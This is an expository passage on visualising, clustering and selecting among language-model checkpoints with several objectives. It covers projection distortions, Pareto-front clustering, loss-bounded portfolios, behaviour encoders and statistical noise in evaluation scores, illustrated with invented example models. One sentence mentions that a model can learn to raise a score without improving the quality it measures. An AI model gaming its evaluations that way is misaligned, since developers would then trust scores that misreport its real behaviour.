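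This method can lose information, although Trawiński and colleagues write that it loses none. Several models can share a cell, and one step on the grid may represent a difference of two points or of twenty. The grid can also fold, so that models with similar scores end up far apart. Osika and colleagues describe an interpretable variant, iSOM, which chooses the best-matching cell differently to reduce folds and intersections. They add that non-linear maps of this kind cannot preserve the exact geometry of a solution set. The map may also suggest that models exist in empty stretches of the front, because cells between A and C would have intermediate scores even though nobody has trained a model with those scores.

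### t-SNE and UMAP

The two most popular projections, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point's nearest neighbours close and pay little attention to longer distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. It first converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and the sum runs over all points other than i. The algorithm sets σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get one value pᵢⱼ for each pair.

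On the map, the corresponding value qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance). The algorithm moves the points around to reduce

Σ pᵢⱼ·log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

This sum becomes large when true neighbours are far apart on the map, but grows much less when distant points end up close together. Because σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight group and a scattered group can look equally dense.

UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and then arranges the resulting network. De Bodt and colleagues compare UMAP and t-SNE to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, so its clusters are tighter. Both methods adjust a starting arrangement until small moves no longer improve it, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

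With eight models, the perplexity can be at most 7, and a map would add little to the table. These methods make more sense for hundreds of checkpoints. Even then, a front is often a continuous range of trade-offs, and neighbour-based maps can break it up. De Bodt and colleagues found that, on data from developing brain tissue, UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development over time that other methods showed.

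| Projection | Dominance | Distances | Cluster sizes | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Lost | Correct or too short | Correct or too small | Visible gaps are real, but real gaps may close |
| RadViz | Lost | Too long or too short | Unreliable | May appear or vanish |
| Self-organising map | Readable only from the coloured scores | Measured in cells, not points | Depend partly on the number of models | May be filled by cells that match no model |
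| t-SNE and UMAP | Lost | Roughly reliable only for close neighbours | Unreliable | May appear, widen or vanish |

Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 10 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to each makes the distances about 100.0 and 100.5. The groups are then barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map.

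This construction needs many dimensions. In a space of four scores, at most five points can all be the same distance apart, so a large candidate set with four objectives can't be disguised so completely. A developer who projects hundreds of separate test results has more reason for concern.

Their result on outliers applies to data of any dimension. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the diameter of those other points. However extreme the outlier is in the original data, this ratio cannot be much more than 3.3 on a finished t-SNE map of a large data set, and in their experiments it was seldom above 0.2. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

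Adding a single point can also change the whole map. In another experiment, 400 points in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters under t-SNE. One extra point at the mean of the data became the nearest neighbour of most other points, and the clusters broke up. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but several such points changed its clusters too.

### Network displays

A network display connects related models with lines, whereas readers of a projection have to infer these relationships from distances. In a moGram, proposed by Trawiński and colleagues, each undominated solution is a circle with one sector per objective, and the opacity of each sector shows the solution's score on that objective. The lines show similarity in design, not in scores. For language models, similarity in design could mean similar training settings.

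The method calculates the similarity of every pair of solutions, colours the circles, removes all but the most important lines, and arranges the circles so that few lines cross. In an example with seven solutions, this reduced the number of lines from 21 to 7. A solution with many lines has several close alternatives, which is useful if plans change. The display cannot show dominance, because it leaves out dominated solutions from the start, and the distance between two circles depends more on the layout than on the scores.

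### False neighbours and torn neighbours

A projection can create false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the original data, and torn neighbours, which are close in the original data but not on the map. Trustworthiness measures how well a map avoids false neighbours, and continuity measures how well it avoids torn ones. The best value for both is 1.

*Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formula for trustworthiness:

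T(k) = 1 − 2/(n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of neighbours to check. For each model i, the inner sum covers every model j that is among its k nearest on the map but not in the original data, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank among i's neighbours in the original data. A false neighbour that ranks tenth in the original data is therefore penalised more than one that ranks fourth. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the original data swapped.

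A scatter plot of helpfulness against harmlessness is also a projection, since it drops two objectives. With k = 2, C's nearest neighbours on this chart are G and H, but on all four scores they are G and D. H is therefore a false neighbour of C and D a torn one. H really ranks fourth, so it adds 4 − 2 = 2 to the sum for trustworthiness. D ranks third on the chart and adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the sum for continuity. Over all eight models the sums are 6 and 4, which gives:

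| Projection of the eight invented models | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Is C visibly better than G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness against harmlessness | 0.92 | 0.94 | Yes, on these two objectives |
| First two principal components | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

The PCA map scores perfectly on both measures, but it does not show the only case of dominance in the set. The measures are based on which models are alike, so a developer can't use them to judge whether a map shows which models are good.

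They are also averages, so a high value can hide one badly misplaced model. Some software therefore checks individual points. The package described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* finds groups of neighbouring points that a map has separated and lets the user explore them on screen.

A two-dimensional map cannot always keep neighbouring points together. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an image of a handwritten 8 whose neighbours fell into two groups, one mostly of 8s and the other of 1s. Standard UMAP has to put the image in one place, which hides its connection to the other group, so the paper proposes splitting such points so that they appear in both groups. A checkpoint halfway between two groups of models could cause the same problem.

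### How readers misread projections

People also misread maps that are technically sound. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an online questionnaire to 47 university students and kept 44 of the responses. Each map was based on four of the 13 chemical properties in a dataset of wines. The students answered 97.3% of questions about ordinary scatter plots correctly, but on questions that required interpreting a projection they scored 57.7% for PCA and 56.8% for t-SNE. Guessing would have scored 25%. One t-SNE question asked how far apart two marked wines really were, to test whether students would avoid reading the distance off the map.

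The drop of about 40 percentage points overstates the effect of the projections, because the scatter-plot questions were deliberately basic. Xia and colleagues also tested each student's understanding of the methods. Students with a better understanding of a method interpreted its maps more accurately, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. This doesn't show that teaching people the method would help. The knowledge tests had only five questions each, and some students were told the topics in advance.

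Researchers make similar mistakes in published work. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. From earlier evaluations, they concluded that these two methods are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. PCA and MDS are suitable for judging the distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters and the separation of labelled classes. Many papers used t-SNE and UMAP for all seven of these tasks, and 44% of the papers reviewed gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also found misuse in about half the cases of PCA and MDS. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often used PCA to identify clusters, for which it is less suitable.

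Jeon and colleagues counted a mismatch between method and task as misuse without checking whether the paper's conclusion was wrong, so their figures measure the risk of error more than actual errors. They also disagree with Bergam and colleagues about outliers. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP worked best for finding outliers, but in the fraud example t-SNE hid them. For a candidate set, it is safer to look for outliers in the scores themselves, since an unusual model such as H may be the one the developer wants.

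Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who used projections. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five were unsure how to choose the settings. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) argues that analysts should see this variation, and provides a public collection of more than a million projections for studying it. The paper cites a UMAP chart of American genome data that was criticised for appearing to show clear-cut racial groups, and attributes the sharp clusters to UMAP. As a precaution, a developer can repeat the projection with different starting positions and settings, and distrust any group that doesn't recur.

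### The case for using them anyway

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter argue that two-dimensional maps like those made by t-SNE and UMAP are of little use even for exploration, because the reader cannot know which properties a map has preserved. They built a method that forces any data set into the shape of an elephant. On two measures, the elephant maps preserved distances as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

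Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances. They instead tested how many of a cell's neighbours on each map were of the same type. The share was more than 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. The cell types came from clustering, which could have biased the comparison, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

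Their figures also show the defence's limits. With every method, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original data were among its ten nearest on the map. The map usually places a cell among others of its type, but it rarely shows which of them are most similar to it. A developer who looked for close alternatives to a checkpoint among the dots around it could have the same trouble, though projecting four scores loses much less information than projecting thousands of gene measurements.

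Both sides agree that nobody should base further calculations on a two-dimensional map. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, which the analyst then tests on the original data. Maps have helped researchers find duplicate samples, wrong labels and an unexpected cluster of retracted papers. In a candidate set, a map might similarly help the developer find a checkpoint saved twice or a run filed under the wrong weights, and the developer could confirm either from the scores and training logs.

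## Grouping candidates into clusters

Clustering sorts candidates into groups with similar scores, so that a developer can study one model from each group instead of all of them. The algorithms can work on the scores themselves, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional map. Clustering is most useful when there are hundreds of candidates and the person choosing has time to study only a few. *k-medoids and p-median clustering are solvable in polynomial time* (2018) assumes that a human decision-maker wants fewer than ten. The survey by Osika and colleagues also cites evidence that people can consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. Clustering doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, since every model on the shortlist still has four scores.

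### k-medoids and average linkage

Both methods start from the distance between every pair of models. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance,

d(X, Y) = √(Σᵢ (sᵢ(X) − sᵢ(Y))²),

where sᵢ(X) is the score of model X on objective i. In the invented example, D and E differ by 8, −6, −6 and 4 points, so they are √152, or 12.3, points apart. This formula already contains a value judgement, because it treats a point of honesty and a point of capability as equally important. It also ignores which of two models is better, so the developer should remove dominated models first. Here that means removing G.

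k-medoids looks for k models, the medoids, that lie close to all the others. It tries to minimise

Σ d(X, nearest medoid to X),

where the sum runs over all the models. Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang (2021), in *Clustering-Based Subset Selection in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. The algorithm picks k starting medoids and assigns every model to the nearest one. Within each group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new medoid. The algorithm then reassigns the models and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

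The better-known k-means method uses each group's average scores as its centre, and there may be no trained model with those scores. A medoid is always a real candidate, and outliers affect it less. However, the search for medoids can stop at a poor answer if it starts from the wrong ones. With seven models and three medoids, a computer can try all 35 combinations, but with 300 models and five medoids there are about 20 billion. The 2018 paper proves that an efficient exact method exists for fronts with two objectives.

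Average linkage is a form of hierarchical clustering, the method that can also order the rows of a heat map. Starting from single models, it merges the two closest groups until the required number remains. The distance between groups P and Q is the average over all pairs with one model from each:

D(P, Q) = Σ d(X, Y) / (|P|·|Q|), with X in P and Y in Q,

where |P| is the number of models in P. This method needs no starting guess, and a single run gives a grouping for every possible number of groups. However, it doesn't choose a representative for each group. Chen and colleagues compared two rules for doing so on artificial fronts, taking either the member closest to the group's average scores or the medoid. The medoids covered the front at least as well in every test. In a group of two, both members are equally central, so the developer has to break the tie.

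Neither method is always better. When Chen and colleagues selected 100 solutions from 200 on three-objective fronts, a variant of average linkage covered the front best on average, and an improved version of k-means did worst. When they selected 100 from 10,000, k-means did best. Choosing five models from 300 falls between these cases, with an average of 60 models per group instead of two or 100.

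### Seven models in three groups

The table applies average linkage to the seven undominated models, first with scores in points and then with min–max scaled scores.

| | Scores in points | Min–max scaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| A merges with B at | 8.4 | 0.26 |
| E merges with F at | 9.0 | 0.39 |
| C merges with D at | 11.2 | 0.43 |
| Distance from H to {C, D} | 17.8 | 0.80 |
| Distance from H to {E, F} | 23.9 | 0.77 |
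| Distance from {A, B} to {C, D} | 23.4 | 0.74 |
| Three groups | {A, B}, {C, D, H}, {E, F} | {A, B, C, D}, {E, F}, {H} |
| Medoids | A or B, D, E or F | B, E or F, H |

The first three merges are the same on both scales and leave four groups. With scores in points, H is closest to C and D and joins them. D becomes the medoid of that group, with a total distance of 28.4 to the other two members, compared with 29.6 for C and 35.7 for H. The summary therefore omits the most honest model. A developer who saw only the medoids would think the highest available honesty score was 84, or 82 if F represented the last group.

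Min–max scaling stretches the honesty axis, so H stays separate. It also shrinks the differences in harmlessness between the first four models, so they merge into one cluster. The medoid of that cluster is B, but a developer who picked B could not find positive weights that select it, because a mixture of A and C beats it. C is almost as central, with a total distance of 1.51 against B's 1.48, and many sets of weights select it.

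k-medoids gives a third answer. Of the 35 possible choices, B, E and H have the smallest total distance on both scales, and their groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} and {H}. With scores in points, the total is 43.5, compared with 45.8 for average linkage's groups. But if the usual procedure starts from A, D and F, it stops immediately at average linkage's groups, because neither step changes anything.

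### Whether the groups exist

These disagreements support a basic objection to clustering a Pareto front. Many clustering algorithms assume dense groups with sparse regions between them, while a front is often a continuous range of trade-offs. If there are no gaps, the algorithm still draws boundaries, and their position may depend on the scale or the starting point.

A common test for real groups is the silhouette score. For a model X, it is

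s(X) = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance from X to the other members of its group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that X sits well inside its group. By convention, a model alone in its group scores 0. With scores in points, average linkage has an average silhouette of 0.46 for two groups, 0.43 for three and 0.44 for four, so the test gives no clear reason to prefer any of these numbers. For the three groups based on min–max scaled scores, the average is 0.34, and D scores −0.13 because it is closer on average to E and F than to its own group.

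The reply to the objection is that a shortlist needs good coverage, not natural groups. Inverted generational distance is a standard measure of how well a small set represents a larger one. Chen and colleagues show that when the larger set is the candidates themselves, minimising this distance is the same as minimising the k-medoids total. In the example, B, E and H cover the front better than any other three models, but the silhouette of their groups is only 0.30, so a shortlist can have good coverage without well-separated groups. Descriptions such as "the cautious models" still need evidence of separation, because they suggest that the groups are distinct types.

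Even when the representatives cover the candidates well on average, one unusual model can be far from all of them. *Benchmarking Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets in Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2022) describes an alternative that selects solutions one at a time, keeping the smallest distance between any two selected solutions as large as possible. Starting from A, this method adds F and then H, but starting from D, it adds A and F and misses H.

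No single grouping is reliable, so the developer should check whether small changes produce a different one. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of models that both put together or both keep apart. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The two average-linkage groupings in the table have an index of 0.31, so rescaling changed most of the grouping.

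The developer can also check the clusters by resampling, leaving out one model at a time and repeating average linkage on the scores in points. H stays with C and D when A, B or E is missing, but forms its own group when C, D or F is missing. With hundreds of candidates, the developer can draw random samples instead, or shift the scores by their margins of error. On the min–max scale, an extra three points of harmlessness would move H into the group with E and F.

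A simple precaution is to show the best model on each objective, even if the algorithm doesn't select it. In the example, these models are A, F and H. Adding H to a shortlist of A, D and F also gives the lowest total distance of any four-model shortlist.

### Portfolios with a limit on the loss

Distance measures how different the missing models are, but the developer also needs to know how much worse the remaining choices are. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, define a portfolio that limits this loss. For every set of weights w, at least one model π in the portfolio must satisfy

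J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·(best achievable J_w) − δ,

where J_w is the weighted sum of average rewards, minus any penalty for drifting from the starting model. The tolerances ε and δ limit the proportional and fixed parts of the loss.

A developer can apply the same idea to finished models. For each shortlist in the table below, the last column gives the largest gap between the best weighted sum among all eight models and the best on the shortlist, across all allowed weights. The weights must add up to 1, and some can be zero.

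| Models shown (invented) | Total distance, in points | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, F | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| B, E, H | 43.5 | 5.0 |
| B, F, H | 48.4 | 4.0 |
| A, F, H | 53.0 | 3.7 |
| A, D, F, H | 28.5 | 1.8 |

The loss of 8.9 occurs at weights of about 0.22 on helpfulness and 0.78 on honesty, where H scores 86.0 and D and F both score 77.1. Showing H as well reduces the largest loss to 1.8. Among the shortlists of three, the one containing A, F and H has the worst coverage by distance but the smallest loss.

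Kim and colleagues' PALM algorithm builds a portfolio without training a model for every set of weights. It starts from a grid of weights whose steps are proportional to the weight, down to a minimum size. Even spacing would be too coarse for small weights, since steps of 0.1 can turn weights of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the smaller one. PALM trains a model for one point on the grid, works out which other points that model already serves well enough, and trains another only for a point that is still uncovered. Finally, it removes redundant models.

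Kim and colleagues prove that with d rewards the portfolio has at most

d·(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1)

models, where smaller values of μ and α give a tighter guarantee. This limit is far too high to promise a short list. With four rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which allows a proportional loss of up to 20% plus a fixed amount, it exceeds 80 million. The experiments are more encouraging. PALM's portfolios generally lost less than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, both with fine-tuned language models and with a method that adjusts the output as the model writes. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best model for each set of weights. If training falls short, the shortfall adds to the loss.

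An earlier paper by an overlapping team, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, limits the loss from a different uncertainty. In that work, each reward belongs to a group of people, and the developer doesn't know how strongly to favour the group that does worst. The family of possible rules is the p-mean,

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where xᵢ is the reward for group i. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest reward. The algorithm starts with a very low p, finds how far p can rise before the current policy falls below a set fraction of the best value, and adds a new policy there.

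In a simulation of disaster aid for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, four policies reached 99.8% of the best value at the worst p tested, compared with an average of 88.8% for four policies chosen for random values of p. No portfolio in the three test problems had more than ten policies. Finding the four policies took 43 optimisations, while a method that used only four optimisations reached 92.1%. The guarantee failed in one case, a taxi simulation in which a portfolio designed for 90% achieved 87%, probably because the learned policies were imperfect. For a language model, a portfolio of this kind would help a developer who is unsure how much to protect the weakest objective. It wouldn't cover every set of reward weights, because a p-mean treats all the objectives alike.

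### Clusters of people with similar values

A portfolio that covers all possible weights may include models for preferences that nobody holds. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the people whose preferences matter and learns one set of weights and one policy for each group.

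Each person compares pairs of recorded behaviour, judging which better serves each value and which is better overall. The algorithm learns a reward for each value from the judgements about that value. It then assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall choices, adjusts the weights and rewards, and repeats. During training, it collects more comparisons of behaviour from the policies it is learning.

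The method has so far been tested on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 simulated people held five different sets of weights on following professional practice and on saving lives whatever the consequences. Over ten runs, the algorithm found four or five groups, and the groups' weights correctly predicted 96.8% of the preferences in comparisons held back for testing. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights, it found between four and six groups and predicted 90.8%. The method assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means and disagree only about its importance, which may not be true of honesty or harmlessness.

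In some runs, two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy, so different groups don't always need different models. The same staircase effect appears in the invented example, where a whole range of weights selects E.

### Clustering by scores and behaviour

Conversely, models with similar scores can behave differently. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two water-management policies with similar average results but very different risks of disaster. Its method groups policies by scores and behaviour at once.

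To describe a policy's behaviour, they run it 50 times and measure the importance of each situation s that it meets:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the policy expects after taking action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible actions. A large difference means that the choice of action matters a lot. The five most important situations, each written as a list of numbers, form the columns of a table. The distance between two policies' behaviour is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their tables. This comparison depends on the order of the columns, so two policies with the same five situations in a different order would appear to behave differently.

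The grouping method, Pareto-set analysis (PAN), comes from research on multi-objective optimisation. It starts with random groupings of the policies and repeatedly merges, splits and recombines the groups, keeping groupings with high silhouettes for scores, behaviour or both. The result is a Pareto front of groupings, from which the developer must choose. Osika and colleagues compared PAN with k-medoids, which they ran separately on scores and on behaviour for every possible number of groups. The table gives the hypervolume of the resulting sets of groupings, which can be at most 4.

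| Simulated task | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Mining cart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

PAN was clearly better only on the lunar lander. The paper's description of the experiments lists a mountain-car task instead, so it is unclear which task produced that result.

The highway case shows more clearly what grouping by behaviour adds. The solution set had 12 policies for a car that should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. All 12 avoided collisions well, so the remaining trade-off was between driving fast and keeping right. Grouping the policies by score gave very different clusters from grouping them by behaviour, and the adjusted Rand index between the two was close to zero in most cases. PAN found ten groupings, including some that compromised between score and behaviour. K-medoids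 produced four valid groupings, each of which did well on only one of the two.

One group contained three fast policies with similar scores. Videos showed that two of them overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third stayed far behind the car in front and overtook cautiously. A developer who saw only the medoid's scores would miss this difference. Osika and colleagues suggest showing a video of each group's medoid, but had not yet tested whether any of this helps people choose.

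The method would need a different description of behaviour to work on language models, because most of them don't estimate a value for every possible action. The developer could compare responses to a fixed set of prompts, but the prompts would determine which differences the clustering could find. Mone and colleagues have proposed a diagnostic for mismatches between scores and behaviour.

Clustering can also help explain how a single model trades one objective against another. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) cut recordings of a trained robot into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments with k-means, using silhouette scores to choose the number of groups. They then train one policy on all the recordings and, for each group, another policy on the recordings without that group. If removing a group raises one score and lowers another, the behaviour in that group probably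 contributes to the trade-off.

The next table gives the results for a simulated two-legged runner with equal weights on speed and energy saving. Higher scores are better on both.

| Segments removed | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Group 0: short, slow hops | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Group 1: longer, faster strides | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Group 2: longer, faster strides | 1,273 | 2,360 |

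Removing the slow hops made the robot faster and less efficient, and removing group 2 made it slower and more efficient. Removing group 1 also increased speed, which is harder to explain because its strides looked fast, like those in group 2. Perhaps they were still slower than group 2's. With a weight of 0.75 on speed, removing any one of six groups changed each score by less than 5%, so no single behaviour explained the trade-off at that weight.

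The method needs a new training run for every group, and its results describe a copy of the original model. In the table's setting, the copy scored 1,781 for speed, compared with 1,975 for the original. Rajapakse and colleagues also found that using the silhouette to set the number of groups could produce too few. In a test with a four-legged robot, one group visibly contained two or more separate clumps of segments, so its representative might not have shown a less common behaviour.

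## What the scores do not show

Every chart and grouping so far takes the score vectors as given, so a different chart cannot correct problems in the scores themselves. Two models with nearly the same scores may behave quite differently. A score from a few hundred prompts depends partly on luck, and a model can learn to raise a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

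To group policies by behaviour, Osika and colleagues used a method that needs an estimate of the value of every possible action, while the method of Mone and colleagues needs only recordings. Mone and colleagues record each policy 50 times, listing the situations it met and the actions it took. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each recording into three numbers, and the average over the 50 recordings gives the policy's position in a three-dimensional "behaviour space".

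The encoder is trained without labels showing which recordings are alike. It processes every recording twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, which gives two slightly different results. Training makes these two results more similar to each other and less similar to the results for other recordings. It does the same with shorter segments, so the encoder also learns brief patterns of movement. An extra penalty keeps the encoder using all three dimensions.

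The next step is to check whether neighbours on the Pareto front also behave similarly. Mone and colleagues calculate trustworthiness and continuity for each policy's two nearest neighbours, using these measures to compare scores with behaviour rather than a map with the original data. They also make a scatter plot by starting at one end of the front and moving repeatedly to the nearest policy not yet visited. They plot each move as a point, with the distance in scores on the horizontal axis and the distance in behaviour on the vertical axis. A point at the upper left represents two policies with similar scores but different behaviour, while one at the lower right often marks a sparse stretch of the front.

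They first tried this on two versions of Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. In the Smooth version, the treasures lie along a descending curve, so going a little further brings a little more treasure. In the Left–Right version, they lie on both sides of the start, and two policies with similar scores may head in opposite directions. To check the encoder, they also described behaviour by hand, counting moves left, right and down.

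| Version | Description of behaviour | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left–Right | Learned encoder | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Left–Right | Counted moves | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Smooth | Learned encoder | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Smooth | Counted moves | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The encoder separated left from right without any hint that direction mattered. It also added some noise. In the Smooth version, all the steps along the front are equal, so the points on the scatter plot should coincide, but the learned behaviour distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55.

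Mone and colleagues then studied two simulated robots. MO-HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with two objectives, speed and low effort, and its front had 80 policies. MO-Hopper is a one-legged jumper with three objectives (forward progress, jump height and low effort), and its front had 160 policies. Trustworthiness and continuity were both 0.991 for HalfCheetah, while Hopper had a trustworthiness of 0.945 and a continuity of 0.951. A developer might conclude from these figures that similar scores mean similar behaviour.

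The scatter plot for Hopper showed several exceptions, in which neighbouring policies on the front behave differently. In the videos, policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt actions, while policy 51 stays upright and moves smoothly. Policy 83 jumps aggressively and often loses its balance, while policy 84 makes smaller, safer movements. Balance is not one of the three objectives. The two overall measures did not reveal these pairs because the measures are averages and depend only on the order of the neighbours, not on the distances between them. For HalfCheetah, the team could see no clear difference between the two policies it examined, 12 and 13.

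The method flags pairs for a person to inspect. As Mone and colleagues stress, it can't determine whether a difference matters, since that depends on what the people involved want. With more than two objectives, the route along the front is only a rough guide. The results also depend on an encoder that Mone and colleagues tuned by hand. Two simpler encoders scored slightly higher than it for trustworthiness on Hopper (0.967 and 0.968) but gave less reliable distances on Deep Sea Treasure. A high trustworthiness score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is good. The policies for each robot came from a single training run.

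All of these tests used simulated control tasks, not language models. To work on a language model's responses, the encoder would have to separate differences in behaviour from differences in wording, which is harder than distinguishing left from right in a control task.

### Noise in a single score

Suppose that harmlessness in the invented example is the share of prompts that a model handles safely, and that the developer tested D and E on separate sets of independent prompts. D passed 82% and E passed 88%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this case. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

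1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n),

where p and q are the two pass rates and n is the number of prompts per model. With 200 prompts the margin is 7.0 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 13, and D may be the more harmless model.

| How the developer tested D and E (invented) | Margin on the 6-point gap |
|---|---|
| 200 separate prompts each | 7.0 |
| 400 separate prompts each | 4.9 |
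| The same 200 prompts, results correlated at 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 separate requests each, in four wordings | up to 13.9 |

The third row shows the benefit of a paired comparison. If both models answer the same prompts, some of the luck in the choice of prompts affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, pairing helps about as much as doubling the number of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general, because it makes a test more sensitive without more data.

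The last row shows the opposite problem. Four wordings of one request are not independent prompts. If a model treats them all alike, 200 prompts written this way contain only as much information as 50. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on mathematics problems translated into several languages. Published margins may often be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the correct margin would be between 12 and 17 points instead of 7.

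Asking each model every question several times reduces the variance of its score, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Even C's dominance over G is uncertain. If every score were a pass rate on 200 separate prompts, and the true gaps were exactly those in the table, a repeat of all four tests would show C dominating G only about one time in five. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) warns that a person choosing from noisy scores may pick a dominated solution over the one that dominates it.

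### Fronts made of lucky results

Noise blurs a front and makes it look better than it is, because a candidate with a lucky score is more likely to end up on it. According to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), most of the solutions that appear undominated in a noisy problem were "lucky" in their evaluation.

For a single objective, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the error. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the best of K measured scores overstates the truth on average by

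(1 − h²)·σ·κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.42 for eight draws and 2.51 for 100). Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 82%, and the developer tests each on its own 200 prompts. All the variation is then noise, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the best checkpoint will appear about 6.8 points better than it is. If half of the variance were real, the error would be about 4.8 points. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to the winner, which is common among checkpoints from the same training run.

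With several objectives, noise can even make a trade-off appear where none exists. If independent noise is added to each of the four scores of eight identical models, an average of 5.8 models will appear undominated. With 100 identical models, about 28 will. Seven of the eight models in the invented front are undominated, so the count alone is little evidence of a conflict. The size of the differences is stronger evidence, because no plausible amount of noise could produce a gap such as the 38 points of harmlessness between A and F.

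Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Mind the Gap* by choosing models on validation data and testing them on separate test data. They tried random settings for a random forest, a standard classification method, on German credit records. The two objectives were precision (the share of flagged cases that were correct) and recall (the share of true cases that were flagged). After selecting the front on the validation data, they drew two fronts from the same models' test results. The optimistic front contains the selected models that no other selected model dominates on the test data, and the pessimistic front contains those that dominate no other selected model. The table gives the hypervolume of each front.

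| Settings tried | Validation front | Optimistic test front | Pessimistic test front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

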